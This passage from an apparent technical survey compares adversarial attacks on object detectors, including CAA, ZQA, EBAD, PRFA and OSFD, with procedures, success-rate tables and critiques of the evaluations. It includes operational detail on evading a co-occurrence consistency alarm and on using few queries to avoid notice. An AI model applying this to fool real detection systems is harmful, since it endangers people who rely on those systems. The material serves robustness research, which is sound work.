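| VOC, 10 | 17.6% | 26.7% | 29.2% |
| VOC, 20 | 28.9% | 40.3% | 45.7% |
| VOC, 30 | 34.5% | 45.8% | 51.0% |
| COCO, 10 | 10.5% | 13.9% | 17.6% |
| COCO, 20 | 18.6% | 27.9% | 30.4% |
| COCO, 30 | 21.8% | 31.4% | 34.9% |

Random helpers alone account for between half and four fifths of the improvement, probably because an attacker with helpers can try several plans, each with a somewhat different perturbation, while an attacker who changes only the chosen object has one. Context adds another 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points. This gain appears in every row, so it is probably real, but it is a small part of what the paper credits to context.

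The first few helpers improved the success rate most, and the gain levelled off at four or five. The VOC and COCO graphs had an average correlation of 0.90 over the classes they share, so an attacker can build a usable graph without the victim's training images, at least for everyday photographs.

### ZQA: one attempt, planned in advance

ZQA is for an attacker who can submit only one image and gets no answer. The victim also has a second program that checks the detector's list of objects and raises an alarm if any two classes in it never appeared together in the training images. An attack that changes a crosswalk into a boat would fail this check if a stop sign remained in the picture, so ZQA might also change the stop sign into water.

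CAA can try another plan if the first one fails. ZQA has to choose well the first time, so the attacker prepares a table of success probabilities. For each pair of classes, the table records how often the attack turns an object of the first class into one of the second on the surrogate. *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* describes the procedure:

1. Fix the false label for the chosen object.
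2. List the classes that appear with this label often enough in the training images.
3. For every other object in the image, pick the class from this list that has the highest success probability.
4. Compute one perturbation for the whole plan, using up to 50 gradient steps on the surrogate, and submit the image once.

Building the table takes a lot of work. It needs 380 entries for VOC's 20 classes and 6,320 for COCO's 80, excluding same-class pairs, and the attacker needs a new table for each surrogate and budget. The paper says that the procedure ensures a consistent plan, but step 2 compares the helpers' labels only with the false label and not with one another, so two helpers could still set off the alarm.

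An attack counts as successful only if the chosen object gets its false label and the whole list passes the check. The next table gives average success rates on RetinaNet, Libra R-CNN and FoveaBox for 500 VOC images, with Faster R-CNN as the only surrogate. "CAA-style" is the paper's own version of CAA, and its rates include successes in earlier attempts.

| Attack | Attempts | Budget 10 | Budget 20 | Budget 50 |
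|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels, no regard for context | 1 | 15.7% | 27.6% | 28.1% |
| Random consistent labels | 1 | 23.0% | 47.0% | 50.9% |
| Labels from the probability table (ZQA) | 1 | 26.3% | 49.6% | 56.5% |
| CAA-style | 2 | 24.4% | 39.9% | 39.7% |
| CAA-style | 3 | 30.3% | 47.9% | 54.4% |
| CAA-style | 6 | 40.7% | 61.7% | 70.1% |

The probability table adds between 2.6 and 5.6 points over random consistent labels. Consistency adds far more, but much of that gain follows from the definition of success. In one example, the attack that ignored context changed a chair's label to "dog" as planned, but it also produced the labels "bus" and "bird", which set off the alarm. The attack would have succeeded against an ordinary detector, which has no such alarm.

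In a summary, UC Riverside (2022) calls ZQA "even more effective" than CAA, which is true of a single attempt. But with a budget of 10, three CAA-style attempts do better than ZQA, and six do better at every budget. ZQA is useful mainly when the attacker can't query the victim or must avoid raising suspicion.

The paper also calls ZQA resilient to JPEG compression. However, even light compression, at quality 95, lowered the average success rate from 26.3% to 17.4% at a budget of 10 and from 56.5% to 48.9% at a budget of 50, so stronger perturbations survived better. Another common failure was that the object disappeared or got a different wrong label. In one image, the attack was meant to change a horse's label to cat, but the victim detector labeled it a sheep.

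The attacker and defender used the same co-occurrence data in these tests, which favours the attacker. A defender could also check whether objects have plausible sizes and positions, which ZQA does not account for. *GLOW Global Layout Aware Attacks on Object Detection* (2024) extends the approach by requiring plans to satisfy constraints on the layout of the scene as well as on the labels. It generates several plans and scores each for consistency.

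### EBAD: adjusting the weights to suit the victim

EBAD doesn't use scene context. It uses queries to find out how much weight each surrogate should get for a given victim and image:

1. Compute each surrogate's loss on the clean image and set the balanced weights.
2. Run a white-box attack on the weighted joint loss to make a perturbed image.
3. Submit the image to the victim. Stop if the attack has succeeded.
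4. Otherwise pick one surrogate, raise or lower its weight by a fixed amount, and repeat steps 2 and 3. Keep the value that gives the lowest victim loss.
5. Go on to the next surrogate's weight, and return to the first after the last, until the queries run out.

Formally, EBAD looks for

$$\alpha^* = \arg\min_{\alpha}\; L_v\big(x^*(\alpha),\, y^*\big),$$

where $x^*(\alpha)$ is the image that the surrogates produce with weights $\alpha$ and $L_v$ is the victim's loss for the false output. The attacker never searches over pixels with queries. With two surrogates the search is even smaller than it looks, because only the ratio of the two weights affects the sign of the gradient. EBAD then chooses a single number.

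*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), an earlier paper by the same group, introduced the weight search in BASES, an attack aimed mainly at classifiers. BASES doesn't balance the losses first. The table shows what each part adds, using average success rates on RetinaNet, Libra R-CNN, FoveaBox, FreeAnchor and DETR for 500 VOC images. The attacks used Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 as surrogates and made at most five queries. Cai and colleagues used CAA's definition of success.

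| Version | Budget 10 | Budget 20 | Budget 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, no adjustment | 9.8% | 17.1% | 19.1% |
| Equal weights, then adjusted (BASES) | 24.2% | 38.7% | 48.0% |
| Balanced weights, no adjustment | 27.9% | 43.0% | 48.0% |
| Balanced weights, then adjusted (EBAD) | 48.7% | 67.3% | 76.1% |
| CAA | 27.2% | 43.2% | 49.4% |

With equal weights and a budget of 10, the attack fooled YOLOv3 on 91.5% of images but Faster R-CNN on only 27.9%, although it had the gradients of both. Balancing the weights raised the Faster R-CNN rate to 71.1% and nearly tripled the average success on the victims. One attempt with balanced weights did about as well as CAA, which used a context graph and several queries. COCO images were harder to attack, and EBAD averaged 30.6% on them at the smallest budget, about twice CAA's 15.5%.

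Using more surrogates also improves the attack. At a budget of 10, Faster R-CNN alone averaged 28.7% on the five victims. With up to five queries, the average was 48.7% for two surrogates, 57.4% for three, 66.3% for four and 67.7% for five. The improvement levels off, as the cosine formula suggests.

But the second surrogate helped in this test only when the attacker could use queries to adjust its weight. Adding YOLOv3 with balanced weights and no queries gave 27.9%, slightly worse than Faster R-CNN alone. Adding it with equal weights gave 9.8%, far worse. YOLOv3 may have less in common with these victims than Faster R-CNN does.

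It is unclear how much of EBAD's success comes from using the victim's loss and how much comes from having five attempts instead of one. If the first attempt succeeds on 27.9% of images, five independent attempts with the same chance would succeed on 81%. Attempts with similar weights are far from independent, so five attempts without the victim's loss would succeed less often than that, but the rate could still be close to the 48.7% that EBAD achieved. Cai and colleagues don't report a test with five random sets of weights, which would have answered the question.

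EBAD's lead over CAA may also be smaller than it appears in the table. The CAA paper states that its weights balance the losses, but according to the EBAD paper, CAA gave Faster R-CNN only four times YOLOv3's weight. If YOLOv3's loss was 60 times as large as Faster R-CNN's, it still counted 15 times as much after weighting. The CAA-style attack in the ZQA paper used only Faster R-CNN. On RetinaNet, Libra R-CNN and FoveaBox, with a budget of 20, it averaged 57.9% after five attempts, compared with 41.7% for CAA as first published and 69.8% for EBAD. It also had to pass the consistency check, while CAA and EBAD did not have to.

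The same difference makes EBAD's comparison with ZQA unfair. Cai and colleagues took ZQA's success rates from its paper and compared them with their own, which count attacks whether or not the scene is consistent.

### What EBAD needs from the victim

The label "black-box" fits CAA and ZQA well, because CAA needs only boxes and labels from the victim and ZQA needs nothing from it. The label is disputed for EBAD. Winter and colleagues call EBAD grey-box because step 4 compares values of the victim's loss, while Cai and colleagues call it black-box because the attacker can't access the victim's parameters or compute its gradients.

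Both labels follow from the definitions their sources use, but the grey-box label describes the access more accurately. Nguyen and colleagues, who list EBAD as black-box, define a black-box attacker as one who may see predicted boxes and class confidence scores. EBAD as published needs more than that, because it uses the detector's training loss. In the EBAD paper, a detector's output is a list with six numbers per object: a class, four coordinates and a confidence score. An attacker can't compute the training loss from this list because it leaves out the candidates the detector discarded.

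The attack would run unchanged only against a real service that returned either its training loss for a list of false labels submitted with each image, or the raw output for every candidate box before any filtering. With the raw output, the attacker would have to compute the loss, which requires knowing the victim's architecture and loss formula. For YOLOv3 and a 416 by 416 image, the raw output is 10,647 × 85 = 904,995 numbers per query, compared with 42 for a list of seven objects.

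An attacker could adapt EBAD to an ordinary service by replacing the loss with a value visible in the service's output. This is easy for a vanishing attack, where the confidence score of the dog's box can show whether a new set of weights has helped. It is harder for a false label, because the victim doesn't show that label's score until the attack has succeeded. The attacker would have to try different weights without feedback and stop at the first success, much as CAA does with its plans. The attacker could expect at least the 27.9% that the first attempt achieved at a budget of 10, and perhaps a good part of the rise to 48.7%.

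### What surrogates save in queries

Cai and colleagues also ran EBAD with five surrogates as a vanishing attack on ATSS and compared its results with those published for two attacks that use thousands of queries.

| Attack | Surrogates | Queries | ATSS mAP (0.54 on clean images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRFA | None | 3,500 | 0.20 |
| GARSDC | Two | 1,837 | 0.04 |
| EBAD | Five | 10 | 0.00 |

PRFA used 350 times as many queries as EBAD and did less damage. However, the paper doesn't state the perturbation budget for this test, and EBAD received the loss value with each query, while PRFA received only the final boxes and scores. The ratio therefore doesn't measure the benefit of surrogate knowledge alone. Even so, no plausible correction for these differences would close the gap, since CAA also needs at most six queries and uses only labels.

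Surrogates save queries because they indicate which way to change every colour value before the first query, so the attacker only has to choose among a handful of finished perturbations. A PRFA attacker starts with only the positions of the detected objects and has to find out by trial and error which changes matter. Surrogates also make it practical to force specific false labels. Square Attack, which has no surrogate, rarely changed labels in the BlackCAtt tests, though those tests used a different victim model.

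EBAD shifts computation to the attacker's own machine. On a single graphics card, each query took about half a second with two surrogates and one second with five, so ten queries with five surrogates take about ten seconds. Ten similar images are much less likely to attract attention than several thousand.

However, an attacker who searches only over weights soon runs out of options. Most of EBAD's improvement came in the first two steps, and its success rate had levelled off by the tenth query. If no mixture of the surrogates' gradients fools the victim, more queries won't help, whereas a random search can still make slow progress. An attacker could start with surrogates, then switch to random search, and GARSDC comes close to this.

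Surrogates also have to resemble the victim. Perturbations computed on detectors alone had little effect on PSPNet, a segmentation network. After Cai and colleagues added two segmentation networks to the ensemble, the attack had a success rate of 60% to 70% on both detection and segmentation with a budget of 10. In the main detection tests, the surrogates and victims all came from the same open-source toolbox and were trained on COCO. Surrogates would probably resemble the victim less if it were trained on private images, but none of these three papers tests that case.

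## How large the gap to white-box attacks is

An attacker without the victim model's gradients usually does less damage than one who has them. The published gap ranges from almost nothing to more than 90 percentage points of relative mAP drop, partly because researchers compare different things.

### Three definitions of the gap

Let $D_a(s \to v)$ be the relative mAP drop on detector $v$ when the attacker computes attack $a$ on detector $s$. The transfer gap compares one attack on a known and an unknown victim:

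$$D_a(v \to v) - D_a(s \to v).$$

The gap measures what the attacker loses by using another detector's gradients. Some researchers instead test several detectors on the same perturbed images and report $D_a(s \to s) - D_a(s \to v)$. This difference is easier to measure, but it combines the loss from transfer with differences in how robust the detectors are.

The best-attack gap compares the strongest white-box and black-box attacks on the same victim, whatever methods they use. Developers need this figure to judge how much protection they get from keeping the weights secret.

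The effort gap compares white-box and black-box attackers who have the same resources, such as seconds of computation or passes through a detector.

The three can differ a lot. If a white-box attack removes 98% of a victim's mAP using the victim's own gradients but 5% using a surrogate's, its transfer gap is 93 points. If another black-box attack removes 90%, the best-attack gap is only 8 points, because a sensible attacker would use that attack instead.

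### Gradient attacks against a query attack

Liang and colleagues compared PRFA, their random-search attack, with three gradient attacks from other work on transfer. Dispersion flattens the features in the middle of the backbone. DI-FGSM and TI-FGSM attack the box loss and are meant to depend less on the image's exact size or position. With Faster R-CNN's own gradients, Dispersion lowered the detector's mAP from 0.51 to 0.05, DI-FGSM to 0.01 and TI-FGSM to 0.02. PRFA lowered it to 0.21.

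The table shows the results as relative mAP drops. All the gradient attacks used Faster R-CNN, so only the first row is white-box for them.

| Victim | Dispersion | DI-FGSM | TI-FGSM | PRFA images made on Faster R-CNN | PRFA with queries to the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 90% | 98% | 96% | 59% | 59% |
| ATSS | 6% | 11% | 28% | 44% | 63% |
| YOLOv3 | 4% | 4% | 11% | 51% | 47% |
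| FCOS | 6% | 11% | 22% | 50% | 57% |

On Faster R-CNN, the best white-box attack beats PRFA by 39 points. On the other three detectors, the gradient attacks do 68 to 94 points less damage than on Faster R-CNN, and PRFA does more damage than any of them.

PRFA's perturbation budget was 0.05, or 12.75 colour steps, but the paper's main text gives no budget for the gradient attacks, so the two may differ. If the gradient attacks had a smaller budget, the true gap on Faster R-CNN would be larger than 39 points, and their poor transfer might be partly due to fainter changes to the image. GARSDC, a stronger black-box attack that starts from surrogate gradients, removed 93% of ATSS's mAP. The 39-point gap therefore comes mainly from starting a query attack without a surrogate.

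### Forty-nine pairs of detectors

Nguyen and colleagues measured the transfer gap more systematically. They tested every pairing of seven detectors as surrogate and victim, which gives 7 white-box pairs and 42 black-box pairs. They ran EBAD with a single surrogate and a budget of 10 colour steps on 500 COCO images. For the last column, they separately added random noise with the same budget to all 5,000 validation images.

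| Victim | Own gradients | Average of six other surrogates | Best other surrogate | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 17.4% | 10.0% | 14.0% | 5.9% |
| YOLOv3, Darknet-53 | 22.8% | 5.1% | 6.2% | 2.8% |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet-V2 | 43.4% | 4.4% | 7.6% | 2.4% |
| RetinaNet | 27.4% | 11.1% | 19.1% | 5.8% |
| FCOS | 18.3% | 6.6% | 7.7% | 4.4% |
| DETR | 8.0% | 7.9% | 8.8% | 5.5% |
| GLIP, Swin-T | 14.9% | 4.6% | 5.3% | 3.3% |

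Averaged over the victims, EBAD removed about 22% of mAP with the victim's own gradients and 7% with another detector's, which is about two thirds less. Subtracting the effect of random noise widens the gap. Noise alone removes about 4%, so the victim's own gradients added about 17 points and the other detectors' gradients about 3. This comparison is rough because the noise test used more images.

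The choice of surrogate made little difference. The average drop on the other six detectors ranged from 6.4% for images made on DETR to 8.0% for images made on Faster R-CNN. This may be because any noise would cause much of the same damage.

A detector's white-box result is also a poor predictor of how well it resists transferred images. The YOLOv3 with a MobileNet backbone was the easiest detector to fool when EBAD used its gradients and the hardest when EBAD did not. Across the seven detectors, the correlation between the first two columns of figures is −0.23, but with so few points this is not evidence of a relationship in either direction.

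DETR shows almost no gap, but only because EBAD barely works on it, so there was little damage to lose in transfer.

Differences of a few points in this table may be due to chance. When Nguyen and colleagues ran the single-surrogate white-box attack on all 5,000 images, Faster R-CNN lost 22.4% instead of 17.4%.

The gap is much wider if the white-box attacker can use a better method. In the same survey, ten steps of TOG removed 55.6% of Faster R-CNN's mAP and 58.9% of YOLOv3's. (The survey states 60.22% for YOLOv3, but its listed scores, 52.8 before and 21.7 after, give 58.9%.) The best black-box results for these victims were 14.0% and 6.2%, so the gaps between the best attacks are about 42 and 53 percentage points. EBAD was the only black-box attack in that comparison, so a stronger one could shrink both gaps.

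The survey also lists CAA and EBAD with two surrogates, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3. The victims were the same two detectors, so these are not black-box results. Adding the second surrogate made little difference. EBAD removed 22.6% from Faster R-CNN with both detectors' gradients and 22.4% with Faster R-CNN's alone.

### Newer detectors and small objects

Nguyen and colleagues also computed EBAD images on two or four surrogates, with RetinaNet as the victim that EBAD queried, and then showed the finished images to a wide range of other detectors. These included RTMDet, a recent convolutional detector, and GLIP and Grounding DINO, which take text prompts. An asterisk marks a detector that served as a surrogate.

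| Detector | Noise | Two surrogates: all objects | Small | Large | Four surrogates: all objects | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 5.3% | 15.1% | 27.2% | 13.5% | 23.3% | 33.0% | 20.9% |
| FCOS, ResNet-50 | 4.4% | 11.8% | 20.8% | 11.1% | 26.8%* | 30.6%* | 30.1%* |
| FCOS, ResNet-101 | 4.8% | 14.7% | 25.8% | 14.2% | 24.3% | 33.3% | 24.8% |
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 16.6% | 28.0% | 17.5% | 25.5% | 33.2% | 26.9% |
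| RTMDet-L | 3.8% | 7.4% | 17.1% | 5.4% | 9.9% | 23.3% | 8.3% |
| GLIP, Swin-L | 1.9% | 4.3% | 13.0% | 3.2% | 6.3% | 16.1% | 4.3% |
| Grounding DINO, Swin-B | 2.5% | 4.1% | 11.9% | 1.5% | 6.1% | 14.2% | 3.5% |

The newer detectors lost much less. Nguyen and colleagues report drops of under 10% for RTMDet, GLIP and Grounding DINO. That holds for adversarial images made with Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, but with four surrogates, the smallest RTMDet lost 12.3% and one version of GLIP lost 13.6%.

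The two FCOS detectors give a rough idea of how much more an attack harms a detector that is one of its surrogates. The ResNet-50 version was a surrogate only in the group of four, and its loss rose by 15 points when it was added. The ResNet-101 version was never a surrogate, and its loss rose by almost 10 points. Much of the attack's improvement therefore carried over to a closely related detector, and the ResNet-50 version finally lost less than 3 points more than the ResNet-101 version.

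On nearly every detector, accuracy fell more for small objects (under 32 by 32 pixels) than for large ones. This pattern sometimes weakens when the attacker has the gradients. FCOS with ResNet-50 lost about twice as much accuracy on small objects as on large ones when the attacker had no access to it, but about the same on both when it was a surrogate. The Darknet version of YOLOv3, a surrogate in both groups, lost more on large objects. But Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50, also a surrogate in both, lost 8 to 10 points more on small objects. The transfer gap may therefore be wider for large objects, but this is at most a tendency. Noise could also explain part of the loss on small objects, but the survey reports the effect of noise only for all sizes together.

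### A better transfer attack

Winter and colleagues tested EBAD alongside OSFD, which distorts the features of the surrogate's backbone, and the gap was much smaller. All their detectors were trained on COCO, and the test images came from PASCAL VOC. The table shows relative drops in mAP, and an asterisk marks results where the attack used that detector's gradients. CAA and EBAD used Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 together, with $\epsilon$ set to 30. In the EBAD column, YOLOv3 supplied the loss values for the queries.

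| Victim | Backbone | CAA | EBAD | OSFD from YOLOv3 | OSFD from Faster R-CNN | OSFD from Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | Darknet-53 | 92.1%* | 74.5%* | 91.3%* | 70.4% | 67.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 95.7%* | 72.5%* | 90.7% | 95.7%* | 89.8% |
| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 41.2% | 39.0% | 92.6% | 96.7% | 88.7% |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 54.7% | 53.9% | 89.5% | 93.4% | 89.8% |
| Mask R-CNN | Swin-T | 15.8% | 17.1% | 85.5% | 77.6% | 99.4%* |
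| YOLOX | CSPNet | 10.6% | 12.1% | 84.3% | 70.2% | 76.1% |
| DINO | Swin-L | 3.8% | 4.5% | 27.3% | 15.4% | 40.2% |

Adversarial images that OSFD made using YOLOv3 cut that detector's mAP by 91% and the mAP of five other detectors by 84% to 93%. FCOS lost slightly more than YOLOv3.

The table gives the gap between the best white-box and best black-box attacks for the three detectors tested with both. The gap is 5 percentage points for Faster R-CNN (95.7% against 90.7%), 14 for Mask R-CNN and 22 for YOLOv3. These gaps are far smaller than the 42 and 53 points calculated from the survey, mostly because OSFD is a much stronger black-box attack than single-surrogate EBAD.

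CAA and EBAD lost far more in transfer. Both averaged about 25% on the five detectors whose gradients neither attack used, compared with 94% for CAA and 74% for EBAD on their own surrogates. CAA did slightly better than EBAD on FCOS and DETR and slightly worse on the other three. Winter and colleagues write that EBAD transfers better, with YOLOX as their example, but the averages don't support this.

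### Is it the transformer?

DINO is the exception, since even the most effective attack in the benchmark reduced its mAP by only 40.2%. Winter and colleagues conclude that current attacks do not carry over from convolutional networks to modern transformer-based detectors.

Their own table casts doubt on the simple form of this explanation. As in Ding and colleagues' tests, OSFD badly damaged both DETR and a Mask R-CNN with a transformer backbone, so having a transformer was not enough to protect a detector. The convolutional YOLOX lost less to CAA and EBAD than Mask R-CNN did, and in the survey the convolutional RTMDet held up much better than DETR.

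Clean accuracy fits the results at least as well. Among the five unseen detectors in the tests of CAA and EBAD, the more accurate ones lost less mAP, except that DETR lost more than the less accurate FCOS. DINO had the highest clean mAP of all, 89.6. Accuracy itself is unlikely to be the cause, but it tends to accompany larger backbones, better training methods and more data, any of which could give a detector features unlike those of an older surrogate.

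The backbone clearly has some effect. OSFD images from the Swin-based Mask R-CNN removed 40% of DINO's mAP, compared with 27% and 15% for images from the convolutional surrogates. But even the Swin-based surrogate differed considerably from DINO, whose Swin-L backbone is much larger than Mask R-CNN's Swin-T. A cleaner test would run OSFD from a ResNet surrogate on two versions of DINO, one with a ResNet-50 backbone and one with Swin-L.

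Winter and colleagues also never attacked DINO with its own gradients, so their benchmark can't show whether DINO resists only transfer attacks or attacks in general. Yahn and colleagues' results partly answer this question. AFOG removed 87% of the mAP of a DINO with a Swin-L backbone, so DINO is not robust to an attacker who has its weights.

Compared with OSFD's 40%, this suggests a gap of about 50 points between the best attacks of each kind. The exact figure isn't reliable, because Yahn and colleagues used COCO images and the stricter COCO average, while Winter and colleagues used PASCAL VOC and an IoU threshold of 0.5.

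### White-box results that fall apart

Some of the highest white-box scores hold only under the exact conditions of the attack. Winter and colleagues tested the YOLOv3 in MMDetection, a widely used open-source toolbox, on TOG images that had made the YOLOv3 in TOG's own code fail almost completely. The table gives mAP.

| TOG version | YOLOv3 in TOG's code | YOLOv3 in MMDetection |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 78.72 | 75.84 |
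| Untargeted | 1.88 | 59.47 |
| Vanishing | 17.22 | 66.87 |
| Fabrication | 37.09 | 68.15 |
| Mislabelling, most likely wrong class | 20.53 | 70.24 |
| Mislabelling, least likely class | 16.44 | 69.68 |

The untargeted attack removed 98% of mAP from one implementation and 22% from the other. Different weights, image sizes and preprocessing could all contribute, and the test doesn't separate their effects. Knowing that a camera runs YOLOv3 is not enough for a TOG attacker. OSFD images generated with Faster R-CNN, a different design, removed 70% from the same MMDetection YOLOv3.

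AFOG lost most of its effect in Winter and colleagues' resizing test, even with the right weights. Its relative mAP drop on DETR shrank from 84% to 17%, although the perturbation budget was 30 colour steps, nearly four times as large as in AFOG's own paper.

Neither result shows a limit on what an attacker can do with gradients. TOG and AFOG optimise a perturbation for one detector at one image size, while OSFD randomly resizes, rotates and blurs the image at every step. A white-box attacker who expected resizing could do the same. But published white-box scores often come from attacks that ignore such changes, so they overstate how much having the weights helps when attacking a real system.

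White-box results also vary between laboratories. TOG removed 99% of YOLOv3's mAP on PASCAL VOC in its original paper, while Nguyen and colleagues' reimplementation removed 59% on COCO with a slightly larger budget. This 40-point difference is as large as some of the gaps between black-box and white-box attacks that researchers have tried to measure.

### Equal effort

Researchers often give every attack the same number of queries, but a query takes more work in some attacks than in others. Nguyen and colleagues count one query each time an attack gets the victim's output and updates the perturbation. TOG takes a single gradient step per query, while EBAD first runs a whole white-box attack on the surrogates. The table shows both attacks on Faster R-CNN, each using Faster R-CNN's own gradients.

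| Attack | One query | Time | Ten queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOG, untargeted | 16.9% | 0.8 s | 55.6% | 3.9 s |
| EBAD, one surrogate | 24.3% | 5.1 s | 22.4% | 20.0 s |

EBAD does better than TOG with one query but much worse with ten. In running time, TOG is ahead throughout, since it finishes all ten steps before EBAD finishes its first query. The drop in detector performance that EBAD caused even shrank slightly with more queries. Nguyen and colleagues observed that EBAD's average change to the image started at the full 10 colour levels and later fell to about 5.

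Giving every attack the same step limit can also understate those that need more steps. DPatch, which adds a visible patch to the image, removed only 6% of Faster R-CNN's mAP in ten steps, but its original implementation ran for up to 200,000.

PRFA's results give a rough estimate of how much more computation query attacks need than white-box attacks. A backward pass through a network takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so ten TOG steps take about as much as 30 queries. PRFA averaged 3,331 queries on Faster R-CNN, over 100 times as many, and removed 42% of its mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. TOG removed 56%, probably at the same threshold, with a smaller perturbation budget. The two tests used different images, but that could not plausibly explain a factor of 100.

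A transfer attack does most of its computation on the attacker's own machine. In Winter and colleagues' benchmark, OSFD took 44 seconds per image, EBAD 17 and CAA 84. OSFD sends the victim no queries while it builds the perturbation, so the attacker runs less risk of being noticed than with any query attack.

### Budgets, visibility and scores

The next table lists each attack's nominal $\epsilon$, the largest change that Winter and colleagues measured, and the average LPIPS score, where higher means more visible. Phantom Sponges adds one fixed pattern to every image to make detectors report objects that aren't there. The last column gives the average mAP drop on FCOS, DETR, Mask R-CNN, YOLOX and DINO, whose gradients none of these attacks used.

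| Attack | Nominal $\epsilon$ | Largest change measured | LPIPS | Average drop on five unseen detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 10 | 44 | 0.13 | 10% |
| CAA | 30 | 56 | 0.31 | 25% |
| EBAD, queries to YOLOv3 | 30 | 30 | 0.40 | 25% |
| OSFD from YOLOv3 | 5 | 7 | 0.20 | 76% |
| OSFD from Faster R-CNN | 5 | 7 | 0.17 | 71% |
| Phantom Sponges | 70 (L2) | 90 | 0.23 | 14% |

The stronger versions of CAA and EBAD changed images more visibly than OSFD but did a third of the damage, so visibility doesn't explain OSFD's lead. Winter and colleagues had the impression, which they don't present as a study result, that changes were hard to see below an LPIPS of about 0.2 and left clear artefacts above 0.3. Visibility also varied between images. The stronger version of CAA had a mean LPIPS of 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.13.

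The comparison is also less fair because the attacks have different goals. Any error counts as success for OSFD, while CAA and EBAD try to give one chosen object a particular false label. mAP is a poor measure of success for CAA and EBAD because it doesn't show whether the object received the intended label, and the untouched objects in the image keep it high.

The number of objects per picture may explain why the two evaluations of EBAD disagree so much. With Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 as surrogates, queries to YOLOv3 and a budget of 10, EBAD removed 71% of YOLOv3's mAP in Winter and colleagues' tests but 20% in Nguyen and colleagues'. Winter and colleagues used PASCAL VOC, while Nguyen and colleagues used COCO, whose pictures usually contain more objects. An attack that spoils the detection of one object affects half the objects in a picture with two, but only a seventh of those in a picture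 with seven. Other settings may also have differed.

Measures that separate finding from naming give a clearer picture. On DETR, EBAD lowered mAP by 54%, the share of correctly named objects by 34% and the class-blind AP by 20%. (In this part of the benchmark the rows for FCOS and Mask R-CNN are identical, so at least one of them must be wrong.)

The measured drop also depends on the IoU threshold. PRFA's drop on Faster R-CNN is 59% on the COCO average, 42% at a threshold of 0.5 and 67% at 0.75. Many of the surviving boxes were evidently in roughly the right place but fit the objects poorly. A paper that uses the COCO average will therefore tend to report a stronger attack than one that uses 0.5.

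The gap can look very small when measured by success rate. In *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, Phuc, Vuong and colleagues report success rates of up to 100% for white-box attacks and up to 98% for black-box attacks. Both figures are maxima, so their difference isn't an average transfer gap. The attack also has no fixed pixel limit, and any attack will approach 100% success with enough distortion. This one keeps adding to the perturbation until it reaches a chosen success rate or distortion level, or until the detector finds nothing.

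### Shared training data and retrained victims

Nearly all these comparisons use surrogates and targets trained on COCO, which probably makes transfer look easier than it would be against a private system. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, make this criticism of research on image classifiers. In all 18 attacks they list, the surrogates and targets shared class labels, and in most they also shared training images. They argue that an attacker who knows nothing about the target has neither advantage.

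Jalwana and colleagues collected about two million images from services such as Flickr and Google, trained surrogates on part of them and attacked public ImageNet classifiers. Perturbations from surrogates trained on only two classes lowered the targets' accuracy by 11% to 21% on average. The researchers conclude that shared data and labels inflate transfer scores. These surrogates differed from the targets in both training images and number of classes, so the small drops can't be attributed to the images alone.

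Winter and colleagues' work on defences partly tests this for detectors. As a baseline, they trained YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN further on unperturbed PASCAL VOC images. They then apparently reused the perturbed images they had made for the original detectors to test the retrained ones. The retrained detectors resemble those of an operator who downloads public weights and adapts them to new data. The table gives relative mAP drops. In each case, the OSFD images were made on the original version of the same detector.

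| Attack | Original YOLOv3 | Retrained YOLOv3 | Original Faster R-CNN | Retrained Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA, $\epsilon$ = 10 | 84% | 63% | 89% | 75% |
| EBAD, $\epsilon$ = 10 | 71% | 36% | 64% | 53% |
| EBAD, $\epsilon$ = 30 | 75% | 57% | 67% | 60% |
| OSFD | 91% | 89% | 96% | 96% |

Retraining halved the effect of the fainter EBAD attack on YOLOv3 but barely reduced the effect of OSFD. Winter and colleagues attribute the improvement to a better match between training and test images. However, YOLOv3's clean mAP was 75.8 both before and after retraining, so it is at least as likely that retraining moved the weights away from those the attack was fitted to. Both detectors started from public COCO weights, so they are much closer to the attacker's copy than a detector trained from scratch on private images would be.
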